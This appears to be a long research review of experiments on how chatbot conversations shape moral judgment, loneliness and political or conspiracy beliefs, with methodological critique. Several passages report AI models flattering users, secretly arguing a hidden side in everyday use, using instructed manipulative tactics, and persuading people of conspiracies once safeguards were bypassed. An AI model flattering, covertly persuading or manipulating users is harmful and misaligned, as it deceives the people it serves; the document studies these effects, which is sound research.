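If the mean rating is 5 and the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.5, someone who first gave a 7.5 should give about 6.25 the second time, and someone who gave a 2.5 should give about 3.75, even if nobody has persuaded either of them. Teng and colleagues' chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, the same directions they would tend to move without it.

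The steady ratings after the unrelated chats don't rule this out, because they combine high and low ratings, whose downward and upward drifts largely cancel. For scenarios the chatbot discussed, the study's main summary score counts any movement in the chatbot's chosen direction as positive, so drift toward the middle raises the score. For the other scenarios, it counts only upward movement as positive, so drift mostly cancels. Two weeks later, the scores were 0.158 for the discussed scenarios and 0.030 for the others (p = 0.043), but some of that gap would probably have appeared even if the chatbot had said nothing.

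With a mean of 5.58, drift alone would lower 7.48 to 6.98 if the correlation between the first and second ratings were 0.74, and would raise 3.19 to 4.44 if it were about 0.48. People who rate the same scenario twice within a few minutes surely agree with themselves more closely than a correlation of 0.48 implies, so drift is a poor explanation for the immediate rise. It explains the later ratings much better. A fall from 7.48 to 6.81 in two weeks would require a correlation of about 0.65, which seems ordinary for a single question. Even the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which combines several questions into each score, was only a little more stable over five weeks.

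Teng and colleagues checked for this problem in their supplement. They split the ratings from the unrelated chats at 5 too, then compared high ratings with high ratings and low with low. This is the right comparison because both sets should drift about equally. The persuaded ratings moved between the first and second ratings, while the others didn't move detectably. The difference was significant for both leniency (p = 0.045) and strictness (p = 0.008). So the chatbot probably changed people's ratings immediately, although the evidence for leniency is weak.

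The check gives less support to the follow-up results. By then, high ratings in the control scenarios had fallen too, even without persuasion (p = 0.005). The supplement also compares the second rating with the third, but showing lasting change requires comparing the first with the third. Teng and colleagues found that the persuaded ratings held steady while the controls fell, and take this as a sign that persuasion lasted. But that pattern would mean the two groups were getting closer together.

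The next table shows how little might be left. The persuaded ratings are rounded from the study, and the control ratings are invented.

| | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded, started high | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Control, started high (invented) | 7.5 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Effect of persuasion | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

Most of the effect could have survived if the control ratings had been different. For low ratings, the controls also drifted upward, but not significantly, and only about 20 people contributed to that comparison. Lasting change is therefore possible but unproven. It wouldn't be very surprising, since Teng and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations with GPT-4 led to a lasting drop in belief in conspiracy theories.

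The researchers could partly settle the matter with data they already have, by comparing the first and third ratings for high-rated scenarios in both conditions. A new study could avoid the problem by randomly choosing which way the chatbot argues. Half of the people who start at 7.5 would then hear arguments for an even stricter view, and drift would affect both halves equally.

### Weeks of conversation

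Trials with repeated conversations have mostly measured loneliness, closeness and satisfaction rather than moral judgment. They are still the best guide to what could go wrong in a similar trial of moral dispositions.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. The study randomly assigned each person to a text or voice version of a chatbot and to a type of conversation, such as personal or non-personal. The assigned conditions had no significant effects on loneliness, time with other people or dependence on the AI. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

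Fang and colleagues randomised the kind of chatbot, but participants chose how much extra time to spend with it, so the second finding may not be causal. As in the survey of Character.AI users, lonely people may have chosen to chat more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps only partly, since someone whose relationship ends in the second week may both chat more and feel worse by the fourth.

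To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers could randomly assign people to chat for either five or thirty minutes a day. Not everyone would comply, but the researchers should still compare the two groups as assigned, because sorting people by what they actually did would bring back the original problem. This comparison estimates the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned to a condition.

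The null result from Fang and colleagues also applies only to differences between chatbot versions. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so if all versions had made people equally lonelier, the comparison would still have shown no difference.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Chatbot users reported more desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference was gone by the end.

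Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on another result, that people who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had a greater impact on their relationships. This is a correlation between two self-reports, one of which asks people to judge how something has changed them. On average, the word-game players showed a weaker version of the same pattern, even though it's hard to believe that seeing a word game as humanlike affects anyone's relationships.

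*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) used topics closer to the quarrel with the sister. On five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes discussing subjects such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. Depending on the group, the chatbot had a memory of earlier sessions, a summary of a survey about the person, or no personal information. Personalisation changed few of the outcomes. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it as more competent and useful.

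Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but the study had no group that went without a chatbot or had only one session, so ratings could also have grown because people got used to the task and the questions. More worryingly, people became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice with the chatbot that had a memory and the one that had no personal information. This fall is also a before-and-after change with no comparison group, so it could have the same explanation. With the survey-based chatbot, people's comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. That difference between the chatbots is experimental evidence, and for experts it was a significant 0.3 points. Akbulut and colleagues didn't report whether anyone had repaired a relationship.

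The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is the most relevant to sycophancy. Participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations about questionable steps they were considering or had already taken, such as refusing to help someone or ending a friendship. The flattering assistant lowered participants' satisfaction with other people. It also gave less prosocial, more self-focused advice than the other assistants did, and people reported stronger intentions to act on it. Most people in Luettgau and colleagues' study said they had followed a chatbot's advice, so flattery could plausibly change behavior in this way. Nobody has yet checked how participants in such a trial later treated other people.

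Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people to test whether one flattering conversation makes people think worse of the other person in a conflict. Compared with a neutral assistant, the flattering one didn't increase blame or make people less able to take the other person's perspective. This gives some support to the idea that criticism from the disapproving model caused much of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' studies. But blame is a different outcome from readiness to apologise, so both sets of results can be right.

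### How many people a study needs

Small effects need large groups, and an effect that fades is small by the time of the follow-up. For a comparison of two equal groups, with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of d standard deviations, the standard rule is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Asking participants the same question before the study begins lets researchers subtract much of the variation between people. If the first answers correlate at r with the final ones, the required number of participants is multiplied by 1 − r².

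| Effect to detect | People per group | With a first measurement that correlates at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 63 | 32 |
| 0.2 SD | 393 | 200 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | about 800 |

Guingrich and Graziano analysed 78 chatbot users and 77 word-game players. By the simple rule, their study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45 SD. It could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.2 SD drop in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

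Measuring whether flattery has a lasting effect on people's willingness to repair a quarrel would take a large sample. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the effect of flattery on repair ratings was about 0.26 SD, measured straight after the conversation and compared with a critical model. If half of that effect lasted a month, a follow-up without a baseline measurement would need roughly 930 people per group at the end of the study. Researchers would have to recruit more to allow for dropouts.

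### People who leave

Dropout shrinks the sample and can also undo random assignment, for example if people who like an honest argument quit a flattering assistant. Dropout in these trials was modest. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of people for a single follow-up, and Kirk and colleagues kept 89% through four weeks of daily chats. Guingrich and Graziano lost 28 of their 183 participants. Like Akbulut and colleagues, they analysed only people who finished. In *Tailored to you*, this left 992 of the 1,107 people who completed the first session. Unhappy users leaving can't explain the rise in closeness, because the analysis follows the same people throughout, but the finding may apply only to people who come back five days in a row.

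In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of people in the AI groups didn't finish, compared with 10% of people with no AI. They report no significant difference in dropout across conditions (p = 0.36), but the test statistic fits a comparison of three groups, presumably the three with an AI. If all four groups were about the same size, the gap between the AI groups and the no-AI group is bigger than chance would usually produce (p of about 0.01 by a rough calculation). The two figures also measure different things, since finishing meant 12 conversations for the AI groups and two surveys for the no-AI group. These problems would matter for any claim that talking to an AI is worse than not talking to one, but they don't affect the main results, which compare the flattering and neutral assistants.

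Dropout at those rates could hide a real difference between the groups. If half of the people who stay in each group apologise to someone, the true rate for the AI group could be anywhere from 42%, if none of the missing users apologised, to 58%, if all of them did. For the group without AI, the range is 45% to 55%. The true rate in the AI group could therefore be up to 13 percentage points lower or higher than in the other group. These extremes are unlikely, but the plausible effect of flattery on apologies is only about 7 points, which falls well within that range.

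Ibrahim and colleagues used a statistical method that includes the incomplete records. It works if the people who left resemble those who stayed and whose recorded answers were similar. Keeping people in the study is better protection. Someone who gives up on the chatbot after a week can still answer the final survey, and researchers should pay participants separately for that survey to give them a reason to return.

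### Situations nobody discussed

A changed disposition also has to carry over to situations the conversations didn't cover, and none of these trials properly tests that for moral judgment. Teng and colleagues' follow-up used the same eight scenarios as the first session. If a participant still thinks two weeks later that the manager's favoritism was forgivable, he may have become more lenient in general, or he may just remember a good argument about that manager.

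Some results suggest that the influence was narrow. Teng and colleagues also asked how much punishment each character deserved. When the chatbot argued for leniency, punishment ratings didn't change significantly, even for the scenario the participant had just discussed. When it argued for strictness, the ratings rose significantly only at the follow-up. Judgments of punishment and immorality can naturally differ somewhat, but a person whose moral outlook had softened would presumably want to punish less.

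The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues was a broader test that measured intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. After three weeks of discussing personal dilemmas, people with the flattering assistant scored almost the same as people with the neutral one (a difference of 0.01 SD). Answers to general questions change slowly, as with the moral questionnaires, but the trial was large enough that an effect of 0.2 SD would probably have shown up.

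People may need repeated conversations with a chatbot before their impressions of it carry over to their broader beliefs about AI. In Kirk and colleagues' trials, the belief that AI in general is conscious shifted detectably only among people who had talked to their chatbot for a month.

A study could test carry-over in moral judgment by randomly choosing which situations each person discusses and holding the others back until the follow-up. A participant who talked about family quarrels might then be asked about another family quarrel, then a dispute at work, then something with no quarrel in it, such as whether to return extra change to a shopkeeper. The effect would probably shrink with each step, and the point where it disappeared would show how far the change carried over.

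Such a study needs a separate group of people who have no persuasive conversations. Teng and colleagues used each participant as their own control, which requires far fewer participants but assumes that persuasion about one scenario doesn't change ratings of the others. If a chatbot lowers ratings of the discussed scenarios by 0.5 points and of the others by 0.1, the measured effect will be 0.4 and the carry-over won't be detected. The design also leaves two possible explanations for why the high control ratings had fallen by the follow-up. Regression to the mean is more likely, but leniency could have spread from the discussed scenarios to the others.

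### When the model changes before the study ends

AI models are harder to study over several years than drugs are, because a drug stays the same and the models change quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so the model was already more than a year old when they began. It was sensible to use a single version, because otherwise people who joined in April might have talked to a different assistant from those who joined in January. But the longer a study runs, the older its model is when the results come out, and a company may withdraw the version before the study ends.

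Researchers could instead study a commercial product as the company updates it. Guingrich and Graziano did this with Replika for three weeks, but over a year the updates would effectively turn it into several products. The comparison with people who don't use it stays fair as long as both groups start at the same time, but the result is an average over the versions released during the study. An effect that appears in month eight could come from long use or from an update in month seven. Having some people start later would help separate these two causes, because the update would reach them after less use.

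Researchers who use a downloadable model can keep a copy and rerun the study years later, even if the model is withdrawn. Kirk and colleagues used one that was far smaller than the leading models of its time. To partly make up for this, they tested five strengths of relationship-seeking and scored 100 other models, released between 2023 and 2025, on the same trait. The typical model's score rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. On their steering scale, which runs from −1 to 1, the median model of 2025 was at 0.28. Attachment and demand for future companionship peaked at around 0.5 on that scale.

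A study of sycophancy could do the same by testing several levels of flattery instead of comparing one flattering assistant with one neutral one. When a new model is released, researchers could measure how flattering it is and estimate its effect from the study's results. This works only for the trait they varied. A newer model that argues better or remembers what a user said last month might affect people in ways that no setting of the old model could reproduce.

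## Persuasion experiments in surveys and in ordinary use

Some of the largest experiments on how AI conversations affect people are about political opinions and conspiracy theories rather than morals. One of them, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), measured the same kind of influence in a survey and in people's everyday use of an assistant. The everyday effect was about a tenth the size of the survey effect. Studies of flattery have mostly used surveys or assigned conversations, so their results might shrink as much in everyday use.

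### How the standard experiment works

Most persuasion experiments run inside an online survey. Participants first rate how far they agree with a statement, often from 0 to 100. Some of them, chosen at random, then talk to a model with instructions to change their mind. The others usually have a placebo chat, which is a conversation with an AI about something unrelated. Everyone rates the statement again, and some researchers come back weeks later and ask a third time. The effect is

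average second rating after persuasion − average second rating after the placebo chat

usually with an adjustment for the first ratings.

If the model always argues against the participant's first answer, researchers have to measure how far people in the placebo group move away from their own first answers too. Otherwise regression to the mean will look like persuasion, as it may have in the two-week follow-up by Teng and colleagues.

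In this design, the persuasive conversation always takes place because the researchers choose the topic and pay people to discuss it. The result therefore measures how the conversation affects people who have one, but not how many people would have one without being paid.

### Conspiracy beliefs that stayed changed

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the precedent for lasting change. American participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The first study kept only the 774 people who gave a rating of 50 or higher.

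A random 60% of them then discussed the theory with the model, which had been given their reasons for believing it and instructed to talk them out of it. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The rest, the placebo group, talked to the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred dogs or cats. Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the group that discussed the theory than in the placebo group. In a second study, the difference was 12.3 points.

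Costello and colleagues questioned the first study's participants again after ten days and after two months, and the effect had not detectably faded. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. Even if they had all returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

The change also carried over to conspiracy theories that had not come up in the chats. Participants had rated 15 well-known theories beforehand. Belief in the ones they had endorsed at that point fell by 9.4 points after the persuasive chat and 3.3 points after the placebo chat. The fall in the placebo group is probably mostly regression to the mean. Two months later the two groups still differed by 5.3 points.

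So the effect of a conversation of under ten minutes passed two of the three tests for a change in disposition, persistence and carry-over, although the disposition was a readiness to believe conspiracy theories. The evidence on behavior is weaker. People said they were more likely to unfollow accounts that promoted the theory, but the study didn't observe whether they did.

The first study's 16.8-point fall was 1.15 standard deviations, which is very large for a short chat. This is partly because of how participants were selected. The two figures imply a standard deviation of only about 15 points, as one would expect when everyone starts in the upper half of the scale. If the standard deviation had been 30 points, the same fall would have been 0.56 standard deviations.

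Later estimates are lower. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an effect of 0.38 SD among 789 people in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg maintain a living review of such trials. In its November 2026 release, as Velez and colleagues cite it, AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD across nine trials.

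Costello and colleagues think the change lasted because people took the evidence seriously. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true. But accurate evidence can't fully explain how persuasive these models are. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. With its safeguards bypassed, the model was as good at raising belief as at lowering it.

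### What makes a model persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of what makes a model persuasive. Some of the researchers also ran the petition experiments. The study covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers measured agreement on a 100-point scale.

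A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. Using ten times as much computing power in the main phase of training was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 1.6 points, less than the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

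The researchers also randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies from the psychology of moral persuasion did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences. Across strategies, models were more persuasive when they made a larger number of checkable claims.

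Those claims were not always true. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling a Llama model to make things up did not make it more convincing. The trade-off between the number of claims and their accuracy may also be disappearing. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, and 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold.

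A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. This is a clear lasting change, but much less durable than the change in conspiracy beliefs. The reason is not known, but my guess is that someone who has learned that a particular piece of evidence was wrong has something more specific to remember than someone who has become slightly more favorable to a policy.

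### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez and colleagues studied what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and file uploads. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default and offered Claude Sonnet 5 as an alternative. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota in the summer of 2026, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, participants got used to the platform by doing paid tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. They could also import their preferences from the assistant they normally used.

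The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people had an assistant that covertly argued against their view on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone with no conditions attached.
- 1,106 people had the same assistant without the hidden instruction.
- 632 people also had the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income inside the final survey.

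The hidden instruction was to add a sentence or two for or against basic income, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation and offered a natural opening. The arguments opposed each person's existing view of the policy. The few people who were neutral were randomly assigned arguments for or against it.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it relates to many everyday subjects. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to the daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, the assistant had mentioned basic income to 60% of the covert group.

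| | Effect on support, toward the side argued | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 SD | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 |

On a question about payments of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in the share of people on the side the assistant argued for. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its p-value of 0.025 comes from a preregistered one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. Weekly surveys during the study showed no detectable effect and no sign of growth.

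Over the eight weeks, each person in the covert treatment group had, on average, only about 1.2 conversations in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side. Hardly anyone received this treatment daily, so the experiment can't settle whether small influences build up with daily repetition.

### Correcting for exposure

An assistant can't persuade someone with an argument it never makes, so the effect of 0.034 SD averages people who met the argument with people who didn't. If the hidden instruction had no effect on people who never met the argument, then

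average effect of assignment = share who met the argument because of it × average effect on those people

Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than 60% mainly because the assistant sometimes mentioned basic income without taking the assigned side. It also covers only people who answered the final survey. Dividing gives

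0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

Velez and colleagues report 0.068, from unrounded figures, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.136.

The division relies on random assignment and two further assumptions. First, the instruction must have changed opinions only through conversations that count as exposure. If a hedged mention of basic income also moved people a little, dividing by 0.51 attributes that movement to clear arguments and overstates their effect. Second, the instruction must never have prevented anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard. That seems safe, since only about 1% of people with the ordinary assistant heard one.

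The answer also applies only to people whose ordinary conversations gave the assistant an opening. People who never mention work or money might respond quite differently.

Simply comparing exposed and unexposed people within the covert group would be misleading, because people who talk to an assistant about jobs and taxes probably have different politics from people who ask it for recipes.

### Rarity explains only part of the gap

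If rare exposure were the only reason for the small covert effect, people in the covert group who encountered the argument would have moved as much as people who had the open conversation. The covert group as a whole would then have moved by 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD, more than five times what the researchers observed. Correcting for exposure therefore reduces the gap between the open and covert effects from about tenfold to about fivefold.

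More exposure didn't increase the effect either. Velez and colleagues applied the covert instruction to each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion that person would offer during the experiment. The third with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the effect on their opinions was no larger.

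One likely reason is that the covert arguments were short. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. They also appeared in answers to questions about something else, so users had good reason to skim them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuade by supplying a lot of information, which is hard to do in two sentences.

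Timing also matters, because people rated their support straight after the open conversation but days or weeks after most of the covert arguments. Among people who had offered an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.14 SD after correcting for exposure. This is weaker evidence because people selected themselves into the group by what they chose to talk about.

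A smaller experiment on the same platform, run before the main one, helps to separate the effect of hiding the instructions from the effect of the topic rarely coming up. For about a week, the researchers secretly instructed the assistant either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. They also paid participants to discuss social media, so the topic was sure to come up.

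| | Effect |
|---|---|
| Covert arguments, everyone assigned to them | 0.034 SD |
| The same, corrected for exposure | 0.068 SD |
| The same, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 SD |
| Covert arguments on a topic people had to discuss | 0.17 SD |
| One open conversation | 0.36 SD |

The fourth row covers a different topic and uses a balanced assistant as the comparison, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Still, a hidden instruction evidently can persuade people on some subjects. The social media effect fell from 0.17 SD to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to an undetectable 0.03 SD about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions.

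The open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD may overstate how well open persuasion works. Participants answered the same three questions immediately before and after the chat, and they rated it 1.55 SD more likely than the placebo chat to be an attempt to persuade them, so some may have shifted their answers out of politeness. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. If it faded as fast as the opinion changes in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about 0.13 to 0.15 SD would have been left after a month.

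### An old gap, and what was still artificial

Psychologists noticed this kind of discrepancy long before chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Carl Hovland's 1959 paper on reconciling the conflicting results of experiments and surveys on attitude change as early evidence that persuasion looks stronger in experiments than in ordinary life. Experiments supply an audience, which persuaders otherwise have to find for themselves. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial* that winning attention is a bigger obstacle to mass persuasion than making the message more convincing. Costello and colleagues likewise doubt that many committed believers in conspiracy theories would choose to debate those theories with an AI.

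The eight-week experiment wasn't quite ordinary use either. The researchers paid participants $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations. Participants averaged roughly eight a week, close enough to ten to suggest that they had many of these conversations for the money. Some may well have clicked on a suggested topic about the economy just to reach ten. Participants also answered a question about basic income every week, which could have made them think about it more than they otherwise would, and they knew the study might expose them to persuasion.

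Fewer than one in a thousand invitees signed up. Participants were more politically engaged than voters in general and leaned more Democratic.

Some of these features, especially the payments and the suggested topics, probably made the covert effect larger than it would be in real life. Others could have made it smaller, since the instruction was deliberately restrained and a company could train a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to. But a pushier assistant would be easier to notice. Even the restrained version left people 0.11 SD less inclined to keep using the platform, and they rated it as slightly more biased.

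### Does the tenfold gap apply to quarrels?

Most of what made covert persuasion weak doesn't apply to flattering advice, so this result doesn't justify dividing every survey estimate by ten. Doing so would reduce the 0.26 SD effect of flattery on repair in Cheng and colleagues' live chats to about 0.03 SD, which few people would worry about.

An assistant needs an opening to slip a two-sentence political argument into an answer about something else. In the case of the missed birthday dinner, the man asks whether he was wrong, so the assistant's whole reply is about the quarrel, and he has a strong reason to read it. He can also act on it the same evening, before the effect has had time to fade.

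A chatbot also doesn't need an instruction to take a side. Velez and colleagues told their assistant to argue about basic income, but Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline chatbot favored the user's side without being told to. Most persuasion experiments can't help with this part of the question because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, earlier ones measured changes in people's views but not how often models used manipulative cues.

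Commercial pressure also differs, because a company risks losing customers by adding political arguments but apparently not by leaving flattery at its current level.

There are also reasons to expect the survey estimates to be too high. Outside the study, many of the people in Cheng and colleagues' live chats might have phoned a friend about their conflict or let it drop. An assistant's flattery would then have had no effect on them.

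People who do consult an AI may respond differently from recruits. Someone unsure whether to apologise could be easy to sway, while someone who has already made up his mind and wants agreement could be impossible to sway, because he would have stayed angry whatever the reply. Tappin adds that the realistic alternative for many people is a spouse or a friend, who might be at least as flattering as the AI. If the man's best friend would also have told him that his sister overreacted, consulting the assistant made no difference.

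### How often people bring personal matters to an assistant

The effect of flattery across all users depends on how many ask for this kind of advice. When OpenAI analysed ChatGPT use in 2025, about 2% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. The figure is old for a fast-growing product, and it is a share of messages rather than users. For comparison, Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from late September 2026, in which about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

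A small share of conversations can still involve a large share of users. Suppose that 2% of conversations are about a quarrel and that a user has 65 conversations in eight weeks, roughly the average on Velez and colleagues' platform. If quarrels were spread evenly, the share of users who raised at least one would be

1 − 0.98⁶⁵ ≈ 73%

Quarrels surely aren't spread evenly across users, since some people return to a subject repeatedly and others never discuss it. The assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. The same formula would predict that 89% of people encountered it, but only 60% did. The true share for quarrels would therefore be well below 73%, though it could easily be a third or a half.

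Besides the average effect across all users, the effect on those who ask for advice about a quarrel also matters. A persuader who reaches few people has little effect on an election, because the result depends on the total number of votes. But if flattery makes people who ask for advice about a quarrel less likely to apologise, their families bear the full effect, however many other users never ask for such advice.

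### Randomising when the quarrel comes up

A field experiment on flattery could use Velez and colleagues' platform, but it should assign users to groups when they ask for advice about a quarrel. If researchers assign everyone at the start, users who never mention a quarrel dilute the average effect. Suppose flattery changes readiness to apologise by 0.2 SD among people who ask for advice, and half of all users ask. The average effect is then 0.1 SD, and by the sample-size rule given earlier, the study needs about 1,570 people per group instead of 393.

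The researchers could avoid this by having the platform wait until a user first describes a conflict, then randomly assign that user a flattering or a less flattering assistant. Everyone in the comparison would have raised a real conflict unprompted, so the researchers would not need to correct for exposure. A short survey a week or two later could ask about several events in the user's life, including whether they had been in touch with the other person in the conflict, without revealing which conversation prompted the survey.

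The platform would have to recognise a quarrel from the user's opening message, because the assistant's reply could affect how the user tells the rest of the story. Only each person's first quarrel would give a clean comparison, because someone who has just been told he was right may be quicker to bring the assistant his next one.

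## Predicting effects on people from model answers

A field experiment on quarrels would take months and hundreds of participants per group, and the company might replace the model before the experiment ended. Scoring a model's answers is far quicker and needs no participants. Developers would therefore like a measure of the answers that can stand in for the human study, so that a better score means a better effect on users.

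### What a stand-in has to do

A score for a model's answers is a valid stand-in for their effect on people if changing the score changes that effect by a predictable amount. A correlation between scores and outcomes across conversations doesn't establish this, because the user's story can influence both.

Suppose that half the people who bring a quarrel to an assistant did little wrong and half were clearly at fault. The assistant sides with 80% of the people who did little wrong and 20% of those at fault. Its answers don't influence anyone. Later, 20% of the people who did little wrong apologise, as do 70% of those at fault.

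| | Assistant sided with the user | Assistant did not |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations | 50% | 50% |
| User later apologised | 30% | 60% |

If the developer retrained the assistant never to side with anyone, the number of apologies would not increase, although someone who had only these figures might conclude that siding with users halves it.

A proper test of whether a model's score predicts its effect on people would randomly assign them to versions with different scores and compare the effects. Comparing two versions can show that the score matters, but estimating how much it matters requires several. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot's first response helped predict how far people converged, but that response also depended on the task and what the user had typed.

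### The action endorsement rate

The rate that Cheng and colleagues used to compare 11 models is a natural candidate for a stand-in:

action endorsement rate = clearly approving answers / (clearly approving + clearly disapproving answers)

They calculated it on three datasets. One had 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had also answered. Another had 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the top comment blamed the person who wrote the post. The third had 6,560 statements about possibly harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

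| | Human answers | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts that blamed the writer | 0% | 51% |
| Possibly harmful actions | not measured | 47% |

The article's headline result is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did, which must mean percentage points. On the requests for advice, humans approved 39% of the time and the models 87%, a gap of 48 points but a relative increase of 123%. On the Reddit posts, the human rate is zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated. Reading the 49% as a relative increase would put the models' rate on advice requests at 58%, far below the actual 87%.

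The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts where commenters blamed the writer. A model that picked between the two verdicts at random would score about 50%, so the 51% rate could reflect either flattery or bad judgment. The advice requests are better evidence of flattery, since people and models answered the same questions.

A more serious problem for a stand-in is that the rate leaves out most of the answers. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the answers to the advice requests, and depending on the model it labelled 57% to 86% of them as neutral or only implicitly approving. Cheng and colleagues excluded these because human annotators couldn't reliably tell the two categories apart, which is a reasonable decision. But it means that two models can have the same rate and approve of very different numbers of users. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored 91%. As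 a share of all their answers, though, GPT-4o clearly approved in 19% and GPT-5 in 39%. If clear approval is what influences people, GPT-5 would influence about twice as many, and the endorsement rate would not reveal it. (All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants.)

The live-chat experiment gives some support for using the endorsement rate to predict effects on people, since a very large difference in the rate led to a 0.49-point difference in repair. The effect of smaller differences is unknown. If one model endorsed nearly everything and the other nearly nothing, and the effect were proportional, cutting an assistant's rate from 90% to 70% would raise the average repair score by about 0.1 points. It's also possible that only outright criticism makes a difference, in which case the cut would have an effect only if the assistant started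 telling people they were wrong.

The flattering model also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often than the second model did, and it may be better to score those mentions than approval.

### Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind directly tested whether a measure of a model's output predicts the model's effect on people. They ran nine experiments on manipulation with Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the UK, the US or India), with 10,101 participants in total.

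Participants first gave a view from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, this was support for a proposal such as letting police use live facial recognition. In finance, they split a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- a conversation of at least five turns with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the proposal, and instructions to use manipulative tactics
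- the same kind of conversation with a model that had the hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive
- a set of static cards that also argued for one side.

Afterwards participants gave their view again and faced two choices with apparent consequences. They could sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser, and they could give up or stake part of their bonus. (The charities, funds and supplements were invented, as participants learned in a debriefing.)

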